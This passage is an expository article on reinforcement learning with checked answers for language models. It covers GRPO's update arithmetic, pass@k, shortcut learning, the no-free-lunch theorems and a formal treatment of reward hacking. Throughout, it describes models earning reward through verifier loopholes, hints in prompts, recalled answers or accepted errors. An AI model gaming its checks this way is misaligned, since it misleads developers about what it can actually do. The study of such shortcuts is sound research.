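# Shortcuts and reasoning in reinforcement learning for language models: the evidence, the conditions and the no-free-lunch theorems

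## How reinforcement learning on checked answers works, and what counts as a shortcut

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more probable. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and logic, where answers are easy to check. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), links the method's rise to the "reasoning models" of 2024 onwards, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer.

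The check usually covers only the final answer. A model earns the same reward whether it reaches a right answer by a method that would work on any problem of the kind or by something that happens to work on the training problems, such as a lucky guess or a hint left in the wording. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to reason or only to earn the reward, and have argued it with both experiments and mathematics. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, in an idealized version of the training where each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any update that raises average accuracy must lower the success rate on some problem. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the training procedure and on what people mean by "shortcut" and "reasoning".

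### The training loop

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models. Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before RLVR begins. It can be a raw text predictor or, as with Tülu 3, a model that developers have already tuned on preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better).

In each training step, the training program picks a set of prompts, each the text of a problem. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each answer normally opens with a chain of thought, the working that comes before the final answer. A verifier, the checking program, extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones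 less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a raw text predictor for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers sampled for each of 32 questions at every step.

Verifiers are simple programs. For grade-school word problems, the Tülu team's verifier compares the last number in the text with the known solution. For code, DeepSeek-AI ran test cases. The rules for finding an answer can change the score of the same model. When the Tülu team scored models on MATH, a set of competition problems, using three rules instead of one to find the final answer raised some scores by up to 10 points.

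Nothing in such a reward depends on how good the working is. DeepSeek-AI left the chain of thought free on purpose, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model could explore. (They did add a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the working inside the right tags.)

### The arithmetic of the update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the workhorse rule for the update. The older standard algorithm trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. If the *G* answers to one prompt earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer *i* gets the advantage

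$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when its advantage is negative. The full formula also limits how much one batch can change the model, and it usually penalizes drift from a reference copy.

Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The answer is 1, because the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of four. The model writes eight answers. In one, it works out the cycle and gets 1. In three, it writes that such problems usually come out to 1 and gives 1 as its answer. The other four are wrong. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Together, the three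 guesses are therefore reinforced three times as much as the one worked solution.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact form of this. With *c* of *G* answers accepted, the update for the prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{c\,(G-c)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of the parameter changes that would make each accepted answer likelier, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the rejected ones. In the example, guesses supply three quarters of $\bar{s}_+$.

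That leaves out the four rejected answers, and they matter a good deal. Adding up the advantages by strategy gives quite different results depending on where the failures came from:

| The four rejected answers were | Total for the method | Total for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated failures | +1 | +3 |
| more guesses, of 2, 3 or 4 | +1 | −1 |
| the right method, with a slip in the arithmetic | −3 | +3 |

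A strategy becomes more likely when its acceptance rate is above the group's average. Even a quite unreliable shortcut can therefore become more common, as long as its answers are accepted more often than the model's other attempts at the time. In the bottom row, the update makes a sound method less likely because it is hard to execute. This calculation treats strategies as separate, although a real network produces all of them from shared parameters. Liu's proof uses the same simplification, with strategies shared across prompts.

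The way GRPO scales rewards also bears on shortcuts. If only one answer in eight passes, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a lone lucky guess on a hard problem much more strongly than a lucky guess in an evenly split group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), says that nearly decided prompts, where almost all answers pass or almost all fail, give the strongest signal. That is true of the rare answer but not of the prompt as a whole. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the multiplier for the whole prompt is σ, which is 0.33 for the one-in-eight group and 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse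 it.

The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. A token in a 20-token guess therefore carries twenty times the weight of a token in a 400-token derivation. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a false step in an accepted solution more likely, along with the correct steps.

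If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 5%, all eight fail about two times in three. As Liu and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning has no signal if the base model never samples a right answer. Shortcuts create a worse problem than a missing signal. If the base model finds the method for a hard problem once in a thousand tries and a passing guess once in twenty, the checker will accept about fifty guesses for every derivation.

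### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the result with the same kind of check. The probability that a single sampled answer is correct is pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy. The probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct is pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

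and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. The averaging has consequences. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves one and never solves the other. With ten tries the first model's score is about 99.9%, while the second is still at 50%. Large values of *k* therefore show how many problems are within a model's reach at all, and pass@1 shows how reliably it gets there.

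To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random *k* of the *n* include a correct one. For the eight answers above and *k* = 2 this comes to 0.79. Putting the observed rate of one half into the simpler formula gives 0.75, and Chen and colleagues show that this substitute is biased.

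Pass@k counts any answer the verifier accepts. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. So on questions with few possible answers, a high score at large *k* is poor evidence that the model has a method for solving them.

### Rewarding the answer or the working

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also judges the intermediate steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. It also measured the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step, which checking only the answer would miss. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses the same concern by defining a solution as wrong if it contains even one bad step. Step-by-step feedback used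 to require human labour. For example, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released 800,000 human labels on single steps.

GRPO can use either an outcome reward or a process reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and the steps after it, so training can make some parts of an answer more likely and others less likely. A process reward could give a low score to the remark that such problems usually come out to 1, even though the answer is right. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) argues more generally that outcome rewards give no guidance about the reasoning, which leaves room for memorized patterns and surface cues.

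A process reward closes a gap left by checking only the final answer, but it needs a judge for each step. No simple program can check free-form working, so the judge is usually another trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and open to exploitation. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of their reasoning tasks for this reason.

### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work on these pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white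 pixels (the moons are smaller). The network used position. Testing it on new pictures from the same source could not reveal this, because they followed the same pattern. On pictures that broke the pattern, the network did no better than chance.

The training data fitted all three rules, so it could not show which one the network's makers wanted. RLVR likewise cannot distinguish between two strategies that earn the same verdicts on the training problems, because the verifier's verdicts are the only information the algorithm receives. A shortcut here is a strategy that earns reward on the training problems but fails when a feature irrelevant to the task changes. A general method keeps working on new, longer or relabelled instances of the same task.

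This definition of "shortcut" is slightly wider than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who class rules that fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source separately, as overfitting. For a language model, it makes sense to count recalled answers as shortcuts because they also earn reward, and because supposedly new test problems may have been in the training data.

### Four kinds

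Some shortcuts exploit a gap in the verifier. If the checker for the remainder problem accepted any text containing the digit 1, an answer listing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example. The task is to find a rule for which trains go east, given two examples: train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that trains with a red car go east. But the list "train0 east, train1 west" also reproduces every label, so a verifier that compares only labels accepts it. An accepted error is an answer that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. Reward hacking occurs when measured reward rises during training while performance on the intended task falls or stays the same.

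A flawless verifier does not prevent shortcuts when the prompt reveals the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* by using each problem's answer as its question number. Animals also find such cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were actually smelling the paint.

A model can recall a memorized answer without any cue beyond the problem itself. Its pretraining text may have included both the problem and the solution, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reciting the answer. When this happens with test problems, researchers call it contamination, and the test score is no longer evidence of skill.

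Some shortcuts are rough heuristics that are often right. For example, "remainders usually come out to 1" works as long as problem setters favor exponents divisible by four. Heuristics are the hardest kind of shortcut to judge because no sharp line separates them from methods, and a rule that is right 95% of the time may be worth knowing.

Only a verifier gap causes wrong answers to be marked as right. When a model uses cues, recall or heuristics, the rewarded answers are correct, so a better check of the final answer doesn't prevent these shortcuts. The categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, Zhang and colleagues also trained with a verifier that accepted any multiple of 5. A model that had learned to answer in multiples of 5 would seem to be using an odd heuristic to someone who hadn't seen the verifier.

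### Three tests in place of "genuine reasoning"

The phrase "genuine reasoning" names nothing that anyone can measure. Three narrower questions can stand in for it.

One way to detect a shortcut is to change something irrelevant to the task and check whether the answer still passes. Helff and colleagues rename the trains but keep their colours, so a rule about red cars still gives the right labels, while a list of the old names fails. Zhang and colleagues remove the hint from the prompt and ask again, or close the loophole in the verifier and mark the same answer again. An answer that passes only with the hint or loophole in place counts as a shortcut. Both methods require some idea of where the shortcut lies. Comparing a single answer with the hint to a single answer without it is also noisy. A model that ignores the hint and solves the problem half the time will, by chance, pass with the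 hint and fail without it in a quarter of cases.

One way to tell a sound method from a shortcut is to test it on longer problems. Anyone who can add three-digit numbers column by column can add thirty-digit ones. Recalled answers don't help with problems that weren't memorized, and heuristics often fail as problems get longer. But accuracy also falls with length when a model uses a sound method and makes occasional mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes ten steps without error in 90% of cases and a hundred steps in only 37%. A drop much steeper than the error rate per step would produce suggests a shortcut.

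*Do the written steps cause the answer?* Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the chain of thought off after each token and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its eventual answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

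where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. A value near zero means that the answer was settled before the working began. A companion measure, sufficiency, concerns the reader. The researchers delete the answer from the working, then ask a second model to infer it, once with the question in view and once without. If the two replies match, the working was enough by itself. It is a lenient standard, as Yu and colleagues admit, since working can pass it with steps missing.

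These tests can disagree. A model may add 7 and 5 correctly however the problem is worded, yet write working that has no effect on the result. It then passes the test of irrelevant changes and fails the test of causation, though the addition is not a shortcut. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy can rise in training while causal importance falls, and they suspect that the tasks needed no written working. Conversely, in the guess about remainders, the sentence "such problems usually come out to 1" may well produce the answer, and the answer survives any rewording of the problem, but the strategy fails when the exponent becomes 102, where the remainder is 4.

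Which test matters most depends on how the model will be used. A developer who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar problems should care most about its scores on changed and longer instances. Those scores are of little use to someone who plans to supervise the model by reading its chain of thought if the written steps had no part in producing the answer.

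## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and what follows for learning from reward

The no-free-lunch theorems generalize the star-and-moon example, where several rules fitted the training data equally well. The best-known version proves that no learner outperforms another when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The part of the argument that matters for RLVR doesn't depend on that average, which is easy to dismiss because almost nobody faces all possible problems.

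### Three bits in, one bit out

A function that turns three bits into one has eight possible inputs, each with two possible outputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct output for every input except 011 and 100: 0 for 000, 001 and 010, and 1 for 101, 110 and 111. Four of the 256 functions agree with all six observations, and between them they give the two unseen inputs every possible pair of outputs.

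| Function that fits the six observations | Output on 011 | Output on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| the majority of the three bits | 1 | 0 |
| a copy of the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the first bit and at least one other are 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the first bit is 1 or both others are | 1 | 1 |

Any learner's answers for the two unseen inputs match one of these rows. Suppose they match the majority rule. If the true function is the majority rule, the learner gets both inputs right. If the true function copies the first bit, it gets both wrong, and under either of the other two functions it gets one right. Its average accuracy across the four functions is one half. Any other row gives the same four scores in a different order, so every learner averages one half, including one that guesses by flipping a coin.

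*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through the same 256 functions using bowls of oatmeal, which are tasty or not depending on their temperature, colour and smell. Whichever six inputs the learner saw, and whatever their labels, four of the functions fit what it saw, so the average over all 256 functions is also one half.

### Wolpert's theorem for supervised learning

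Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. The theorem counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, scores each answer simply as right or wrong, and gives every possible target function the same weight. Under those conditions every learning algorithm *A* has the same expected error, which for two labels is

$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\left[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac12$$

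Here *f* is the true function, *U* is the uniform distribution over all possible functions, *S* is the training sample, and $L_{\bar S}$ is the error rate on inputs outside *S*.

The theorem depends on these conditions. If seen inputs counted too, a learner that remembered its six labels would average seven right out of eight in the example, while guessing by coin flip would average four. The theorem can also fail with some other ways of scoring errors.

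Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the algorithm that does best on it. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, each procedure beats the other on equally many target functions. The theorem also implies that a low error rate on a large training set, even with a limited class of candidate rules, does not by itself make a low error rate on unseen inputs probable.

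Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems concern what anyone can prove about learning algorithms without assumptions about the target. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, he wrote in his paper on them that some algorithms do perform better in the real world. A blog post, *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), says that people often cite the paper but rarely read it, and suggests a plainer summary, that you can't learn from data without making assumptions.

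### The same argument for search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extended the idea to algorithms that search for the lowest or highest value of a function. Suppose three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a searcher who wants a 0 may open two. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Any strategy finds a 0 in six of them, because the first box opened holds a 0 in four, and the second holds a 0 in half of the other four. No strategy does better, since the contents of the first box give no information about the others.

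The theorem assumes a finite set of points to search and a finite set of possible values. If *a* is the search algorithm and $d_m^y$ is the sequence of values it finds in *m* evaluations at distinct points, then

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)$$

is the same for every *a*. On average, then, an algorithm that always climbs finds low points as well as one that always descends. The count ignores repeat visits and running time, and it leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which rely on the known structure of partial solutions. Wolpert and Macready also show that the uniform average isn't essential. The result holds for some other weightings, for example if each point's value is an independent draw from the same lopsided distribution.

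The no-free-lunch theorem for search concerns values at points the search has already visited. RLVR is a search for reward, so the theorem bears on whether training finds rewarded answers at all, but the base model supplies the kind of prior knowledge that the theorem excludes. The theorem for supervised learning is a better guide to whether the rewarded answers come from something that carries over to other problems, because that depends on unseen inputs.

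### A version without the average

The version in a standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), is harder to dismiss. It applies to any learner that sees fewer labelled examples than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner there is a task, meaning a distribution over inputs and labels, on which some predictor makes no errors but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, has an error above 1/8. This error is measured over all inputs, seen and unseen. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof of this version, with every step checked by computer.

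The proof is short enough to sketch.

1. Pick 2*m* inputs, let each be equally likely, and consider every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most *m* of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen.
2. Take any unseen input and pair up the labellings that differ only there. The learner gets the same training data from both members of a pair, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for exactly one of them.
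3. Averaged over all labellings, the error is therefore one half on the unseen inputs and at least one quarter overall. Some particular labelling must be at least as bad as the average.
4. An error that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must be above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7.

The third step uses the uniform average only to find one bad task, so the proof doesn't assume that real problems arrive at random. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone would care about that task.

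| Theorem | What it scores | Role of the uniform average | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpert | errors on unseen inputs | an assumption | all learners tie |
| Wolpert and Macready | values found at distinct visited points | an assumption, which can be loosened | all search algorithms tie |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | errors on all inputs | a step in the proof | each learner fails on some learnable task |

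### From labels to reward

Now let a verifier take the place of the labels. Reinforcement learning calls the model's rule for choosing what to write its policy. If *V*(*x*, *y*) is the verdict, 0 or 1, on answer *y* to prompt *x*, training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[V(x,y)\right]$$

of the policy π over the training prompts *D*. Two policies that pass equally often on each of those prompts have the same *J*, whatever they would do elsewhere. With the six known inputs above as prompts, a model that takes the majority and a model that copies the first bit both earn full reward. A GRPO group that mixes the two therefore changes nothing, since every answer passes.

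This argument needs only two policies and the fact that the algorithm learns about the task through verdicts. It doesn't average over possible worlds. If anything, reward provides less information than labels. When a question has a thousand possible answers, a label identifies the correct one, while a rejection rules out a single wrong one.

The six observations also don't establish that majority is the intended method and copying the first bit is the shortcut. For a user who wanted the first bit, majority would be the shortcut, and a training procedure that always chose it would fail that user on both unseen inputs. Something other than the verdicts must therefore determine which rule the model learns. The four obvious candidates are the base model, the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and the selection of training prompts.

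The base model's share is easiest to make exact. In the idealized training that Liu analyses, where a policy is a mixture of separate strategies, the weight of strategy *j* after training time τ is proportional to $w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}$, where $w_{0,j}$ is its weight in the base model and $f_j$ its average acceptance rate. The odds between two strategies are then

$$\frac{w_{\tau,a}}{w_{\tau,b}} = \frac{w_{0,a}}{w_{0,b}}\; e^{\tau (f_a - f_b)}$$

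If the shortcut and the method earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A base model that copies the first bit nine times as often as it takes the majority will still do so at the end of training, although the two strategies will have replaced the ones that fail. Assuming equal reward also favours the method, which may earn less because of slips in execution. If those slips make it fail on one prompt in ten, and the shortcut never fails on the training prompts, the odds shift towards the shortcut by a factor of $e^{0.1\tau}$.

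In a real network the strategies share parameters, so practicing one can make another more likely. The odds of using each strategy can then drift even when they earn equal reward, and the architecture and the optimizer affect that drift. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, think that architecture matters much more than the optimizer. They point out that networks can generalize well when trained without the randomness of the usual optimizers, and even without gradients. They argue that a network's design makes solutions that generalize easier to reach because these solutions take up more of the parameter space. That evidence comes largely from ordinary supervised training. RLVR starts from a base model that has already had far more training than the reinforcement learning will add, so the starting point probably matters more there than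 it does for a network with random parameters.

Prompts with new inputs can rule out some of the tied functions. Adding 011 with the answer 1 rules out copying the first bit and one other function in the table, which leaves two candidates. Repeating the original six inputs any number of times would not rule out any of the functions.

### Real problems are not random

One objection to Wolpert is that the uniform average assumes a world in which learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, the observed data give no information about the labels of unseen inputs, however much data there is. It is therefore unsurprising that all algorithms perform equally well on average under this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this criticism from earlier work and endorse it.

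Goldblum and colleagues put numbers on how strange that universe is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Among all bit strings of a given length, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ have a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits. A uniform average is thus almost entirely an average over noise. Their own no-free-lunch theorem makes the consequence explicit. For *n* examples with random labels from *C* classes, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier *p* satisfies

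$$\text{CE}(p) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\right)$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels, ln *C* is the score of blind guessing, *K*(*p*) is the complexity of the classifier and *c* is a constant. A classifier can beat guessing on noise only by being long enough to store the labels.

Real data look nothing like this. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections far below the size that random labels would need. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and fed the result to networks built for photographs, which still generalized well. Language models are also biased toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from small formulas (for example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives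 0, 3, 8, 15) and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

Wolpert had an answer to the general form of this reply. Knowing that the world has *some* structure doesn't justify a particular algorithm, because there are as many structures that would favour its rival. Wolpert and Macready express the point geometrically. An algorithm's performance is

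$$P(d_m^y \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a)\,P(f)$$

an inner product between what the algorithm does on each problem and how often each problem comes up. It does well if the two line up. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for supervised learning. Read this way, the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that networks and real data do line up, both leaning towards the simple. That evidence is empirical, and Wolpert's theorem never ruled it out.

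Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that defenders of machine learning should not have to prove that the universe favours the usual algorithms, since Wolpert has given no reason to assume a uniform distribution over learning problems, or any distribution at all. They also think the theorems wrongly treat learning algorithms as functions of data alone. Many standard methods also take a model as input, meaning a class of candidate hypotheses or a prior distribution over them, and one can prove that such a method does about as well as its model allows. In this sense, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the worst cross-validation score, even though no single choice of model is good everywhere. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that this justification is always relative to the model.

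RLVR fits this picture rather well, because GRPO is a generic procedure with the base model as its second input. It therefore makes sense to evaluate GRPO relative to a given base model and set of prompts. The same algorithm may bring out a general method in one base model and a shortcut in another, and neither outcome would be enough to judge the algorithm itself.

### When the shortcut is the simplest solution

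So a preference for simple solutions is enough to make learning work in general, in a world where simple solutions tend to be right. But it does not necessarily prevent training from producing shortcuts. In the three-bit example, the simplest of the four remaining functions copies the first bit. A learner that strongly prefers simple functions would choose it and, if the task was to find the majority, would get both unseen inputs wrong.

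The guarantees that come with simplicity don't help here. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound on how much worse a rule *h* can do on new problems than on its *n* training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the error rate in training, *R* is the error rate on new problems and *K*(*h*) is the length in bits of a program for the rule. Take 10,000 training problems, δ = 0.01, a shortcut that needs 100 bits and a method that needs 1,000, both perfect in training. The bound allows the shortcut an error of about 6% on new problems and the method about 19%. The method may do far better than its bound. Still, the guarantee is tighter for the shortcut.

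Shortcuts are consistent with the bound because its "new problems" are new problems from the same source. A shortcut that relies on a cue will keep working on those, but the bound does not cover problems without the cue. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner generalizes badly from test cases outside its training distribution. Their reply to Wolpert concerns only the first kind of failure, and most shortcuts in RLVR lead to the second.

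Whether a bias towards simplicity favors a shortcut or the general method depends on the kind of shortcut. At ten bits per answer, a memorized list of answers to 10,000 problems takes 100,000 bits and grows with every problem added, while a procedure for long addition stays the same size. The bias therefore favors the method over memorization, and more strongly as the number of problems grows. Shortcuts that rely on cues or rough heuristics take few bits to describe, so the bias favors them over the method.

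RLVR adds a complication because training starts from a pretrained base model. The relevant measure is presumably how much training has to add to that model, which is closer to what theorists call conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. Training has to add almost nothing for the model to recite answers it memorized in pretraining. It also has to add little for the model to use a long method if the base model already has the pieces.

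A network may also be unable to carry out a simple method, because a short program can take many steps to run. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. They report that on problems with recursive structure, transformers have learned shortcuts that generalize poorly. A chain of thought loosens the limit on computation, since the model does more with each step it writes, but it can only work with a finite length of text.

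### When a proxy reward can be hacked

So far the verifier has been right about every answer it judged. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what happens when the reward used in training is only a stand-in, or proxy, for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

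$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Some change of policy then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. With true values of 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that counts every room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning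 the kitchen alone (true value 3).

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but rewards that are unhackable under such fixed choices can become hackable when a model chooses partly by chance. For example, a model might respond to a single prompt by solving the problem, making a guess that the verifier wrongly accepts, or failing. The true reward is 1 for solving and 0 otherwise, while the verifier gives 1 for solving or guessing. If the model must always respond the same way, the rewards are unhackable because they never rank two options in opposite orders, although each gives some options equal scores. If its responses can vary, a model that solves the problem half the time and otherwise fails averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that solves it 40% of the time, guesses 30% of the time and otherwise fails averages 0.7 with the verifier but only 0.4 in true reward, so the two rewards rank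 these models in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this generally happens. Their first theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, if neither the true reward nor the proxy is constant, the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds for the set of policies with nearly optimal reward and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets.

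For finite sets of policies, by contrast, a second theorem guarantees that every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line. If one of the two scores higher under the true reward, any proxy that scores them differently must either be equivalent to the true reward or reverse its order.

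The first theorem applies to RLVR only in the idealized case where training could produce any policy. A language model that writes texts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary does fit the setting of finitely many states and actions, with each partial text as a state. But the policies that one network can represent have no volume in the space of all policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ texts of just three tokens, and for the set of policies to have volume, the network would need to be able to adjust its next-token probabilities after each of those texts independently. No network has that many parameters. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues show by example that a harmless proxy may or may not exist. Strictly speaking, parameters stored at finite precision give a finite set of policies. The second theorem then guarantees that *some* harmless proxy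 exists, but not that the verifier a developer already has is one.

A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked in training. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and assumes nothing about the route that training takes. It is symmetric, so an excellent policy that scores badly on the proxy counts against the proxy just as a cheat does, though training is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser one for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. It counts optimizing the proxy as hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under the base policy. In the example, going from 50% solved to 40% would count under either definition. Going from 30% solved and 10% guessed to 40% solved and 60% guessed would not count under the looser one, even though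 most of the new reward came from guesses.

An unhackable proxy gives less protection than the word suggests. The definition permits ties, so a proxy can score two policies equally even when one is much better. For example, the model that must always do the same thing earns full marks from the verifier whether it solves the problem or guesses. As in the three-bit example, the reward doesn't determine which it does.

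### Two later uses of the name

Recent papers on RLVR use "no free lunch" for different claims. Liu's theorem concerns the loss in pass@k that comes with a gain in pass@1. It compares a model before and after an update on a fixed set of prompts. It doesn't average over possible problems, and it needs an assumption about how strategies divide the prompts among themselves that the classical theorems don't need. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, use the phrase to warn about training on a model's own confidence, which helped at first in their experiments but later did harm. Neither result follows from Wolpert's theorem, and the replies to Wolpert don't affect either one.

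## What decides whether training finds a shortcut or a general method

A shortcut and a general method that pass equally often earn the same reward, as in the three-bit example. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that training can come to rest at any mix of accepted answers, so the final mix depends on the path training took. Theorists have proposed that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, or whatever is closest to the base model, and these two rules can give opposite predictions.

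The rule about closeness comes from *RL's Razor* (2025). It concerns policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, which adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Under some regularity conditions, they converge to

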